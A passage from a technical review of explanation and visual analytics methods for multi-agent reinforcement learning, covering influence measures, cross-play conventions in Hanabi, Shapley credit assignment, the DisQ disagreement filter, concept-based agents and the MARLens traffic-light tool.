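A third diagnostic, *task switching*, summarises which actions each agent uses during evaluation. The published formula applies a softmax to the action counts, which exaggerates small differences. An agent that took one action 25 times and another 20 times would get shares of 99.3 and 0.7 percent, when the true shares are 56 and 44. Khlifi and colleagues report that one action dominated under MAPPO, and plain percentages would show how strongly. The same diagnostic did provide a useful lead on a warehouse task, where the successful algorithms relied heavily on the "do nothing" action and the Q-learning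 methods, which failed, had not learned to use it. Researchers had previously blamed the failure on scarce rewards.

Another approach is to compare the policies themselves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules that approximate an agent's policy and measures the distance between two sets of rules, in wording and in meaning. It compares rules from different stages of training and from different agents, in a cooperative warehouse task and in a game with an adversary, partly to detect changes of strategy that leave the return the same. The rules can use only features that the user has defined in advance, and a large distance shows that a policy changed but does not identify which other agent, if any, prompted the change.

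### Training logs and false influence

Non-stationarity can also make agents appear to influence each other when they don't. Suppose two robots in separate buildings each enter their own corridor in 90 percent of episodes in the first half of training and 10 percent in the second, and their actions are independent within each half. Over the whole log, both enter in 41 percent of episodes, compared with the 25 percent expected if their actions were independent, and the mutual information between their actions is about a third of a bit. This dependence arises only because both robots changed their behavior at the same time.

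Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how seriously this affects transfer entropy, the prediction-based measure of influence. The usual safeguard is to shuffle one agent's series many times and flag a pair only if its actual transfer entropy is higher than nearly all the shuffled values. At the usual threshold, this test should flag about 5 percent of unrelated pairs by chance. In each of two games, the researchers tested 2,000 pairs of agents, with the two agents in each pair taken from separate training runs. On logs of whole runs, the test flagged 100 percent of the pairs in a social dilemma and 99.95 percent in a coordination game.

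The agents explored less and less as training went on, so all their series drifted. Shuffling a whole series destroys its drift, which leaves the real pair looking special by comparison. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried several repairs:

| Treatment of the log | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across the whole run | 100% | 99.95% |
| Discard the early, drifting part of training | 3.05% | 11.8% |
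| Shuffle only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks keeps the drift in the comparison but still breaks the moment-to-moment link between the agents. When the researchers inserted links of known strength, this method detected 82.5 percent of them in the social dilemma and 89 percent in the coordination game. However, false alarms rose to 9.8 percent in a version of the social dilemma with four learners instead of one. Even so, a tool that draws influence arrows from training logs should at least calculate them separately for each stretch of training.

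*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) shows what a display organised by training time can add. It plots several information measures, which capture prediction rather than causation, over the course of training on three small tasks. One measure, similar to transfer entropy and expressed as a percentage of its largest possible value, rose above 15 percent in the speaker-and-listener task. But it stayed low in a task where the agents could keep sending each other their goals, and their use of memory declined. Returns alone would not have revealed this difference between the teams, which were all trained with the same algorithm.

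### A fixed opponent

An analyst can find out whether a team has changed by testing every checkpoint against the same opponent. Agarwal, Latif and colleagues (2022) did this in *Visualizing the Evolution of Multi-agent Game-playing Behaviors* for Pommerman, a game in which two teams of two agents lay bombs on an 11-by-11 grid. They retrained a successful neural-network team called Skynet955 from scratch. After every 1,000 epochs they recorded 50 matches against Hakozaki Junctions, the tree-search program that had won the 2018 competition, for a total of 600 matches across 12 checkpoints. In each match they counted how often agents showed 13 behaviours, such as laying bombs, standing idle, killing themselves and picking up power-ups that an enemy had uncovered.

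The tool has three linked views. One compares the two teams on all the behaviours at once, another shows each behaviour in a small line chart across training, and the third plots every measure against every other. The line charts show that Skynet955's idle spells became less frequent up to epoch 7,000 and then more frequent again. The match results gave little sign of this reversal, because Hakozaki Junctions won most of the matches throughout.

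Because the opponent followed the same rules at every checkpoint, the reversal must come from Skynet955 or from chance variation between matches. It is harder to tell which agent was responsible because the main views add the two teammates' figures together. Forty idle spells could mean twenty each, or forty by one agent and none by the other. Clicking on a line chart opens a larger version with a separate line for each agent. This is sensible for two agents per team, but the user has to suspect a difference before looking for it.

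The correlations need more caution. Agarwal and colleagues found that idle spells and bombs were strongly negatively correlated (−0.812), and they suggest that rewarding one of the two behaviours might be enough to improve both. But 13 behaviours and three match results form 120 pairs, compared across only 12 checkpoints, so several strong correlations would appear by chance. Any two behaviours that drift during training will also correlate, for the same reason that unrelated agents appeared to influence each other in Papadopoulos and Psannis's experiments. Agarwal and colleagues did not retrain the agents with a changed reward, which would test their suggestion.

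Testing against a fixed opponent takes extra computing time, and a very strong opponent may win so often that real progress doesn't show in the results. Results against a single opponent can also be misleading. Suppose an agent's training takes it from paper to scissors to rock. Against an opponent that always plays paper, it draws, then wins, then loses. A chart of these results would look like improvement followed by collapse, even though the three strategies are equally strong overall. Using several varied opponents makes this less likely. In cooperative tasks, the equivalent is a set of fixed partners, which the analyst also has to choose.

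### Checkpoints against checkpoints

Recent displays of training mostly follow one learner or compare finished agents. *UNIPO* (2026) draws the training metrics of language-model fine-tuning as rings around a circle. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, uses a grid with a row for each task and a column for each checkpoint to show which tasks the agent has learned to solve and which it has forgotten. The tasks stay the same, so a change along a row reflects a change in the learner. Among multi-agent tools, *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents* (Lee, Rhee and Shin, 2025) compares 216 snake-game agents trained under different settings, and Kitware's *MIXTAPE* lets users compare training runs. Zhang and colleagues note that MADDPGViz displays data collected during multi-agent training.

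A grid like the one in LEGO-RL can be adapted to several learners by replacing the tasks with saved versions of the other agent. Suppose A enters 80 percent of the time early in training and 10 percent late, while B does the reverse. Each cell gives the expected reward when the two versions work together:

| | Early B (enters 10%) | Late B (enters 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early A (enters 80%)** | 2.64 | −1.28 |
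| **Late A (enters 10%)** | 0.68 | 2.64 |

An ordinary reward curve shows only the two cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They are equal, so the curve would be flat, as if nothing had happened. The other two cells show that both robots changed, and that neither change would have worked without the other. Each column shows the effect of changing A while B stays fixed, and each row shows the effect of changing B while A stays fixed. For competing agents, the same kind of table also shows cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new version beats the one before it but the first beats the third.

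An analyst can often reuse versions of the network saved during training, without training anything new. Papoudakis and colleagues describe how modern self-play methods save these versions and choose opponents at random from the current and earlier ones, so that the agent learns to handle a wide range of play.

Running the matches takes the most computation. With 12 checkpoints per agent, two agents have 144 pairings, or 7,200 matches at 50 each. Four agents have 12⁴ = 20,736 combinations and would need more than a million matches. A smaller plan takes each of the 12 complete teams and replaces one member at a time with one of its other 11 versions. This requires 540 combinations, counting the original teams, and 27,000 matches. However, it can miss changes that help only when made together. In the corridor table, replacing either robot alone in the early team lowers the reward, while replacing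 both restores it.

The versions paired away from the diagonal never trained together, and each may have learned a different convention for who goes first. A low score there therefore does not by itself mean that either agent has become worse.

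## Coordination and credit when the reward is shared

Two robots that each share the corridor perfectly with the partner they trained with can still collide when an engineer pairs them with each other. A pair earns a shared reward of 4 when one robot crosses while the other waits, but the reward does not show how much each robot contributed.

### What counts as coordination

Agents *coordinate* when each agent's best action depends on what the others do and their policies reliably produce combinations of actions that suit the task. The hundred robots in separate corridors have nothing to coordinate, because each robot's best action is the same whatever the others do.

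Robots can coordinate badly even when their actions are correlated. With the miswired light that shows both robots the same colour, each robot's action predicts the other's perfectly, but the average reward is −2. If A always enters and B always waits, their actions have no mutual information because neither varies, yet the team earns 4 every time. A chart of mutual information would rank the first team above the second, even though the second earns more.

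Helpful behaviour also differs from coordination. A robot that clears litter from the floor may help the team whatever its teammates are doing, but the effect of A entering the corridor depends on B. Entering raises the reward by 4 if B waits and lowers it by 8 if B enters too.

Luck is harder to rule out from a replay. Two robots that choose their moves by coin toss succeed in half of their episodes, so a video of one smooth crossing could show either luck or good coordination. They would succeed ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so a few dozen episodes are enough to tell them from a well-coordinated pair in this example. In larger tasks, an easy starting position can make agents look coordinated when they aren't, so the analyst also needs to vary the starting positions.

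Gross and colleagues define a *coordination failure* as one that occurs when each agent takes the action it rates highest, but the agents' choices are incompatible. The definition covers two competent robots that meet in the middle of a corridor, but not a robot that drives into a wall through its own incompetence.

### Arbitrary conventions

The corridor has two equally good solutions, since either robot may yield, so chance events in training decide which solution a pair learns. The result is a *convention*, an arbitrary but consistent choice, like driving on the left.

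Suppose robot A learns to enter and B to wait in one training run, and the reverse happens in another. Both pairs earn 4 in *self-play*, where agents act with the partners they trained with. *Cross-play* pairs agents from different runs. The two robots that enter then earn −4 together, and the two that wait earn 0. The average reward drops from 4 to −2, although all four robots still choose the action they estimate to be best.

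*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) showed how large this loss can be in the card game Hanabi. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints about colour or rank to help each other play cards in order. Agents trained with a leading method of the time averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play, but 2.52 in cross-play with agents from other runs of the same method. The training curves recorded only self-play, so they did not show the low cross-play scores.

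Two charts in the paper show conventions. One is a grid with a row for each first player and a column for each second player, coloured by the pair's score. If agents work well only with their own partners, the high scores lie along the diagonal. The other chart shows how often an agent takes each action after each action of its partner. For instance, it showed that one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". This chart averages over all the situations in 1,000 games, so it could miss a convention that applies only in certain situations.

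Other-play, a training method from Hu and colleagues, makes many of these codes useless by shuffling the game's interchangeable labels separately for each agent in every training episode. In Hanabi, for example, the colours are interchangeable, so a code based on blue fails when one agent's blue is the other's red. In a simpler game, two agents that have not trained together each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play each settle on one of the nine, so they average about 0.11 points when paired, while agents trained by other-play settle on the tenth and earn 0.9.

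In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

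Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later found that a standard algorithm can do even better with one changed setting. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they gave agents a larger bonus for acting unpredictably during training, then had the trained agents always take their most probable action.

| Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
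| 2 players, small bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 players, larger bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 4 players, small bonus | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 players, larger bonus | 24.34 | 24.10 |

Anyone who compared these teams by self-play reward would slightly prefer the ones that fail with strangers.

The larger bonus does not always work. In one guessing game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send a free signal, reveal the animal for a penalty, or end the game and gain 1 point. Free signals need an agreed code, so strangers do best if Alice reveals the animal. Forkel and colleagues found that Alice learns to do this when she is trained with a large bonus and the penalty is 3 points. When the penalty is 8 points, revealing would still earn 2 points overall, but Alice learns to end the game because Bob's guesses during training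 are too unreliable, even after he sees the animal.

In some tasks, removing arbitrary conventions also leaves agents with no way to coordinate. If the corridor robots are interchangeable and have no light, both must follow the same rule. The best rule is for each to enter with probability 1/3, which gives an expected reward of 4/3. To do better, they need a signal that both can read within the episode.

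*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two agents that must pick the same card out of five. Agents trained with other-play did no better than chance. The paper's method, MATE, adds a map of where the partner's network is attending and trains each agent to focus on the cards its partner will look at next. Agents from different runs then picked the same card in 82.3 percent of games. The score fell back to chance when the researchers removed the attention map, the training on cards or the shuffled labels. Plotted side by side, the two agents' maps converge on one card. Unlike most saliency maps, these maps are an input to the partner's policy, so a viewer sees the signal the agents use.

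*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents that avoid conventions may still fail with partners that rely on them. A cross-play grid is therefore most useful when it includes the kinds of partner the agent will meet in practice.

### Dividing a shared reward

A common method of credit assignment comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games in 1953. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, with each credited for the change in reward when it joins. The *Shapley value* averages that change over every possible joining order:

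φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents, S is a group that does not include agent i, and v(S) is the reward when only the members of S are present. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The credits add up to the full team's reward minus the reward with nobody present. An agent that never changes the reward gets zero credit, and agents that contribute equally to every group get equal credit.

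Calculating v(S) requires choosing an action for each absent agent, because the corridor's reward depends on both robots' actions. Suppose A enters and B waits, earning 4. The table shows the reward for each group, and the resulting credits, under three ways of choosing a missing robot's action. If a missing robot copies its teammate, there is nobody to copy when both are missing, so the reward for that case is set to 0, as the formal definition requires.

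| | Missing robot waits | Missing robot tosses a coin | Missing robot copies its teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A present | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Only B present | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Credit to A** | **4** | **0.5** | **0** |
| **Credit to B** | **0** | **2.5** | **4** |

With the coin, for example, A changes the reward from 1 to 0 if it joins first and from 2 to 4 if it joins second, so its credit is (−1 + 2) / 2 = 0.5. B's credit is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. The credits add up to 3, the team's gain over two coin tossers.

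All these credits are correct for the same episode. B gets no credit when the substitute waits, because B was waiting anyway. It gets most of the credit when the substitute might have entered and caused a collision. If a bar chart doesn't show which substitute was used, an engineer could conclude that B is useless, or that A is. The chart should name the substitute beside the bars and ideally let the viewer switch to another.

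### Shapley credits for trained agents

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) is an early example of using Shapley values to explain trained teams. An exact calculation needs the reward of all 2ⁿ possible groups of n agents, so the researchers estimated each agent's credit by sampling. For each agent, they drew a random group, ran one episode with the agent and one without it, and averaged the difference in reward over as many as 1,000 such pairs. With five agents, this took about ten hours on a six-core processor. *MARLens* applies the same Shapley formula to a different problem, dividing one agent's output among its input features.

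The first experiment had three predators chasing a faster prey and used five separately trained teams. When the predators had equal speeds, the ranking by credit matched the ranking by number of catches, and the sampled credits were on average within 5 percent of the exact ones. When the predators had different speeds, the fastest received the most credit and the slowest almost none.

The Shapley values' agreement with the number of catches is reassuring but shows little about the method's value, since anyone can count catches directly. The method would be most valuable for a predator that rarely catches prey itself but drives the prey towards its teammates.

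Heuillet and colleagues' best result comes from Harvest, where six agents gather apples and can kill a tree by stripping it. In their chart, five agents had similar credits and the sixth had almost none. In replays, the sixth wandered without picking apples. The chart implied that the team would do as well without this agent. The researchers tested this prediction by removing the agent from the game, and the team's reward stayed at about 450.

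They also compared three substitutes for a missing agent: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the actions of a randomly chosen agent still in the group. In Harvest, the credits from doing nothing differed from those of another substitute by an average of 73.1 reward units. That is a large difference, because five agents share credit for a reward of about 450, or roughly 90 each.

Heuillet and colleagues consider doing nothing the most faithful baseline. Randomly moving agents hit walls and kill trees, and the researchers argue that these losses lower the credits. This explanation is doubtful, because Shapley credits add up to the trained team's reward minus the reward of a team made up only of substitutes. If random movers mostly lost points, the total credit should have gone up. Lower credits suggest that the random movers also gathered a fair number of apples. Doing nothing is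 also a poor baseline for any agent that contributes by keeping still at the right time, as robot B does.

The credits are averages over many episodes, so they cannot explain a particular episode or justify a particular action, as Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer investigating a single team failure needs a more local explanation.

### When agents' estimates disagree

Trained Q-learning agents already compute an estimate of future reward at every step. Gross and colleagues reason that agents trained on one shared reward should have similar estimates in the same situation, so a large disagreement may warn of poor coordination. They take each agent's highest action value, Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(oᵢ) = max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a), and add up the differences between all pairs:

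D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(oᵢ) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(oⱼ)|, summed over pairs i < j

A state has a *Q-value gap* when D(s) exceeds a threshold λ. In most of the experiments, λ is the 90th percentile of D over the starting states of 25 trial episodes. The testing method, DisQ, calculates D for a proposed starting state and runs the episode only if the state has a gap. Calculating D takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

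The evaluation of DisQ covered four tasks: Simple Spread, with two to six agents; the speaker-and-listener task; Coin Collector, a cooperative search for coins; and Knight Wizard Zombies, in which a wizard heals a knight who fights zombies. The agents in one set of teams shared a single network, while those in the other set each had their own. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was no higher than the 5th percentile under random testing.

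The table shows failures as a percentage of the episodes run, with and without the DisQ filter. Genetic search repeatedly modifies the starting positions that produced the lowest rewards.

| Task and networks | Random starts | Random + DisQ | Genetic search | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
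| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Filtering random starts significantly raised the failure rate in ten of the 16 combinations of task, team size and network type, made no significant difference in five and lowered it in one. Adding the filter to genetic search raised the rate in only eight. But DisQ saves a lot of simulation. In the speaker-and-listener task with separate networks, genetic search with the filter found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250.

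Some exceptions have clear causes. In Knight Wizard Zombies, the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4 percent of the variation in reward, so no method of selecting starting positions could have much effect. With partly trained agents on a shared network, the filter sometimes selected fewer failures than chance, presumably because the value estimates were still poor. In Coin Collector with a shared network, the selected episodes had a higher average reward but more failures, because very high and very low rewards were both more common among them.

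A low reward is not necessarily a coordination failure, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. They checked how often failures coincided with visible mistakes. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, agents collided in 47.6 percent of failed episodes and 21.7 percent of the others. In the speaker-and-listener task, the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in about 99 percent of failures and 64 percent of other episodes. The overall rate was about 66 percent, close to the 67 percent expected if the listener ignored the speaker and chose among the three landmarks at random. These agents had apparently not learned to communicate, so we can learn little about breakdowns in working teamwork from this task, where the filter did best.

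The idea behind the gap also has a problem when agents observe different things. Suppose the corridor robots have their light and never collide, but in 5 percent of episodes the floor is wet and a crossing earns 1 instead of 4. Only A can sense the water. B's correct estimate is always the average, 3.85. A's is 4 on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one, so D is 0.15 when the floor is dry and 2.85 when it is wet. DisQ would flag exactly the wet episodes. These episodes have the lowest 5 percent of rewards, so the evaluation would count them as correctly detected failures, even though both robots estimate correctly and coordinate perfectly.

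Something similar may have happened in the speaker-and-listener task. The speaker knows the target but not where the landmarks are, so only the listener's starting estimate can reflect the layout. A large gap between the two estimates may often mean only that the listener has far to travel. When all agents share one network, their weights are identical, so every gap comes from differences in what they observe.

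Agents can also agree and both be wrong. The two corridor robots from different training runs each learned to enter, and each estimates a reward of 4 because its old partner always waited. Their estimates match, so D is zero and DisQ skips the episode, even though the robots collide purely because they failed to coordinate.

The paper's Simple Spread example has a milder form of the same problem. Two agents both estimated a return of about −40, and their estimates differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. The episode's reward was −83.07. Some of that shortfall may arise because Q-values discount later rewards and the episode total does not. Even so, the agents' shared error was probably much larger than their disagreement. A display should plot each agent's estimate against the return that followed, with both discounted the same way, so that shared errors are visible too.

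DisQ checks for gaps only at the start of an episode, but they can also appear later. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, 22.3 percent of failures had a gap at the start and another 59.5 percent developed one later. A timeline of D could therefore help when agents have separate networks, where 81.8 percent of failures had a gap at some point, compared with 37.6 percent of other episodes. It would be of little use with a shared network, where the figures were 26.2 and 25.2 percent.

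### Concepts that span agents

A gap in value estimates gives no reason for the disagreement. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, try to supply reasons by making agents calculate their action values from a small set of *concepts*. Nobody defines the concepts in advance. Their method, ELV, works as follows:

1. Each agent turns its history into 16 concepts. Each concept has a probability p of being present, which blends two learned vectors: c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.
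2. An encoder combines the concepts of all agents into a shared context z. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the full state of the game from z.
3. The network scores each concept against z. It also scores pairs made up of one agent's concept and a teammate's.
4. These scores become weights, and each agent computes its action values from the weighted sum of its own concepts.

The second step also takes place during play. Each agent chooses its own action, but the values behind that choice depend on z, which depends on every agent's current concepts. Sun and colleagues still present ELV as a method for centralised training with decentralised execution, and they describe its evaluation as "decentralized greedy action selection". With the published settings, each agent has to supply 256 numbers (16 vectors of 16) at every step. Corridor robots that used ELV would need a radio link,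 and a complete explanation of A's choice would have to include what B had sent.

Sun and colleagues compared ELV with methods such as VDN and QMIX, which learn a value function for each agent and combine them into one for the team. ELV achieved higher returns on a food-gathering task and higher win rates on difficult StarCraft II battles, including more than 90 percent on one of the hardest maps. VDN with ELV also won often on two other hard maps where VDN alone won almost no battles.

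But VDN and QMIX agents act on their own observations, so some of ELV's advantage may come from sharing information during play. In the food-gathering task, ELV and a rival method did about equally well when agents could see far. When Sun and colleagues reduced how far agents could see, the rival's returns fell sharply while ELV's barely changed, which fits this explanation. A fair test of the concepts themselves would give the rival agents the same communication channel.

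There is separate, weaker evidence that people can interpret the concepts. Sun and colleagues labelled each concept by measuring which part of an agent's observation it helped to reconstruct. On a map with three allied units and five enemies, they labelled one concept "enemy unit 1 tracking". During an episode, its activation fell when that enemy was far away and dropped sharply when the enemy died, which supports the label. However, the procedure assigns a concept to every part of the observation, even if none fits well.

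The paper also tests the agents with individual concepts forced off, on a map that the unaltered team won every time. Turning off the concept for an agent's own state, or the one for enemy 3, reduced the win rate to zero. Turning off either of the two concepts for monitoring teammates reduced it only to 90 percent, a loss of one game in the ten played for each setting. The interventions show that some concepts drive behaviour, but those about teammates seem to matter least, which is a problem for a method meant to explain cooperation. The paper reports no study of whether the concepts help people understand the agents.

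The pair scores should be the most informative part for coordination, but the published formula cancels out the effect they are meant to capture. The score for agent i's concept c_k and a teammate's concept c_m is

qᵀ(W[c_k ‖ c_m] + b)

where q is computed from z, and the double bar places the two vectors end to end. Multiplying by W is a linear operation, so the score is simply one term for c_k plus another for c_m. To weight agent i's concepts, ELV adds up the scores over all teammates' concepts and normalises the totals with a softmax. The teammates' terms are the same for every one of agent i's concepts, and a softmax ignores anything added equally to all its inputs. They therefore drop out, and teammates affect the weights only through z.

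The same cancellation affects the paper's chart of how much each agent depends on each teammate. In one battle, agent 1's dependence on agent 3 rose to 0.541 while agent 3 was chasing an enemy, and Sun and colleagues interpret this as agent 1 prioritizing the teammate engaging the key target. In their formula, agent 1's own concepts cancel out of that number, except for their effect on the shared context. If agents 1 and 2 have the same two other teammates, the formula makes them depend on those two in the same ratio, whatever each of them is doing. An arrow from agent 1 to agent 3 would then reflect agent 3's prominence in the team rather than a relationship between the two. A nonlinear layer applied to the joined vectors would allow real pair effects, and an analyst could test for them by changing one teammate's concept while holding z fixed.

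## Visual analytics systems built for several agents

A chart of credit or disagreement addresses one question about a team. With a full visual analytics system, an engineer can start from an unusual reward, find the agents involved and replay the moment. The few such systems built for several agents cover traffic lights, aircraft, agents that learn to communicate, snakes in a video game and units in simulated battles.

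### Four traffic lights

MARLens has the fullest published description. Zhang and colleagues designed it after interviewing six experts, including two professors who had worked on traffic control and reinforcement learning for more than a decade. The experts trained their agents in simulators and judged them mainly by line charts of reward and travel time. One complained that agents sometimes become uncontrollable "and I don't know what happened exactly".

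The example network has four junctions, A0, A1, B0 and B1, at the corners of a square. Junctions with the same letter lie on one north–south road, and junctions with the same number lie on one west–east road. Each junction has its own agent, which every ten seconds gives the green light to either north–south or west–east traffic. When it changes direction, all its lights stay red for the first three seconds. Cars only drive straight ahead. An episode lasts 1,600 seconds, so each agent makes 160 decisions, and the traffic changes every 400 seconds:

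| Stage | West–east traffic (vehicles per hour) | North–south traffic (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 4 | 600 | 1,800 |

The agents learned with MADDPG for about 50 episodes. MARLens records the inputs and outputs of every actor and critic, the queues, lights and rewards, and the position of each vehicle. It then fits decision trees to the networks, as PolicyExplainer does for a single agent. One tree predicts an agent's action from its actor's observations, and another predicts the critic's value from the observations and action probabilities of all four agents. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the trees agree with the networks, so it is unclear how faithful the trees are.

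The user begins with a list of training episodes and can sort it by reward, queue length, travel time or speed loss. Choosing an episode opens a t-SNE map of its traffic, with one dot per time step, and a road map. Wedges at each junction on the road map show how likely each direction is to get a green light. Below the maps, four coloured bands, one per agent, show the lights over time on a shared axis, so the user can see which lights were green together. With two settings at each of the four junctions, there are 16 possible joint actions, but the tool has no chart of how often each one occurs. The user can also replay the traffic from any moment.

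Influence appears in a ring with one arc for each agent. Bars around the ring show feature scores from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Inside the ring, a chord from A1 to A0 means that features of A1 affect A0's decision, and the chord's width is the number of those features. Width is a poor measure of the strength of influence, because one feature with a large effect gives a thinner chord than three features with tiny effects. Splitting each road's queue into separate lanes could also widen a chord without changing how the lights behave.

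Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the chords describe the actors or the critics. An actor receives only its own junction's observation, so a chord based on A1's lights must describe A0's critic, but a chord based on the road from A1 to A0 could describe A0's actor or its critic, since A0 observes that road. One expert saw that many of the highest bars around an agent's arc had other agents' colours and concluded that the agents "tend to observe each other's actions". If the scores come from the critics, they show only that the estimated values depend on other agents, which is one of the weaker meanings of influence.

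Another expert compared the first training episode with the last. In the first, every light gave each direction about the same chance of green, and the estimates of A1's critic barely varied. In the last, the lights let only west–east traffic through during the stage that had no other traffic, and the critic's estimates followed the state of the traffic. All four agents had learned in the meantime, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change in A1's estimates came from A1's own behaviour and how much from its neighbours'.

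The same expert found two clusters in a projection of A1's states, one for each setting of its light. The projection's inputs include the agent's action, its reward and the time step as well as the traffic, so states with the same action will tend to cluster whatever the agent has learned. A projection of the traffic alone, coloured by action, would better test whether the agent treats different situations differently.

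### The episode with the lowest speed loss

Speed loss measures how much traffic slows down. In episode 17 it was the lowest of the training run, yet the reward was well short of the best. An expert who noticed the mismatch opened the episode and saw long green bands for junctions A1 and B1, which had let only west–east traffic through for the entire episode. North–south traffic built up until cars blocked the junctions and held up some of the west–east traffic too. Rewards fell rapidly at every junction except A0. The expert attributed the low speed loss to the west–east cars, most of which lost no speed for most of the episode and so reduced the network's average speed loss.

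Over a whole episode, the planned traffic is the same in both directions, so this policy held up half of it at A1 and B1. The stopped cars must have counted for very little in the average for it to stay low. That could happen if the simulator averages over roads instead of cars, or leaves out cars that cannot enter a full road. The paper does not give the formula, which an engineer would need before using speed loss to compare policies.

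This is the best of the three case studies. The reward already showed that the episode was mediocre, but the bands and the replay showed why, and the expert remarked that such checks used to require writing a program. However, a single-agent tool applied to A1 would also have made the fault easy to see, because a light that never changes is a matter of individual behaviour.

A harder test would be a network in which every light looks sensible by itself. For instance, A1 and B1 might each switch at regular intervals but be timed so that cars released by A1 always reach B1 on red. Each band would look normal, so to find the fault the user would have to compare the two, allowing for the driving time between the junctions.

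### Can a critic explain an action?

A case study of A0 in a test episode raises a more basic problem. The actor's tree depended mainly on how many cars were on the roads into A0 from A1 and B0. At step 200, the road from B0 had many more cars, and A0 let west–east traffic through. At step 1,000, the two roads had similar numbers of cars, so the expert turned to the critic's tree to find out what had determined A0's choice.

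That tree used features of A1, including the cars on its west–east entrances and its probability of giving them a green light. The expert reasoned that A1 was letting west–east traffic through, so if A0 kept its north–south light green, it would send cars towards a red light at A1. A0 therefore switched to west–east. The expert concluded that when traffic is similar in both directions, the critic helps the agent decide.

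The reasoning makes sense as traffic engineering, but it conflicts with the way MADDPG works. Only the critic takes the other agents' actions as input, as the documentation for CleanMARL, a collection of multi-agent learning algorithms, specifies. The objection follows from this difference:

1. In a test episode, A0's actor alone chooses A0's light.
2. The actor's only input is A0's own observation, which does not include A1's current light or the queues at A1's other entrances.
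3. If those had been different while A0's observation stayed the same, A0 would have made the same choice.
4. They therefore cannot be what settled A0's choice at that step.

The same thing happens with the corridor robots. The critic's value for A entering the corridor depends on what B does, but A's actor receives only its light as input. A tree fitted to the critic would have B's action near the top, and a reader could easily mistake that action for a reason for A's choice.

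Descriptions of the algorithm can lead to this mistake. For example, OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* presents MADDPG's critic as a way "to supply agents with information about their peers' observations and potential actions". This describes training fairly, but not a finished system.

A defender of the case study could reply that the critic shaped the actor during training. Perhaps A1 usually gave west–east traffic a green light when A0's queues were equally long, and A0's critic learned to rate west–east more highly in those cases. The actor would then have learned to break ties in favour of west–east. On this view, A1's behaviour explains why A0 has the rule, even though A0 cannot see A1's light when applying it.

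A0 can also detect some of A1's behaviour indirectly, through the traffic. When A1 stops north–south traffic, fewer cars arrive on the road from A1 to A0, and the number of cars on that road is one of the main features in A0's actor tree. A1's earlier choices can therefore affect A0's current choice, but the evidence for this comes from the actor's tree rather than the critic's.

The reply is a good defence of showing the critic, but it does not justify this particular explanation. A critic's tree at one step of a test episode is weak evidence about how the actor learned, because the actor learned from many earlier versions of the critic, which may have rated such situations differently. The tree's path also leads only to the value of the action that A0 took, but a reason to prefer that action would require the value of the alternative as well. For example, west–east with a value of −20 is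 a good choice if north–south has a value of −30 and a bad one if north–south has a value of −10.

A0's reward depends only on its own queues and light changes, so congestion at A1 would matter to A0's critic only if it later affected A0's queues. Traffic might, for instance, back up along the road between them, but the case study does not trace any such effect.

An engineer could test the claim about training directly by using the critic at each saved checkpoint to estimate the values of both of A0's actions in states where its queues are level. If the reply is right, the critic should have rated west–east higher in those states before the actor began choosing it more often. A stronger test would retrain the agents with A1's data hidden from A0's critic and check whether A0 still breaks ties the same way. Each test would need several runs because separate runs can settle on different policies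 even with the same setup, but this should be practical because training takes only about 50 episodes.

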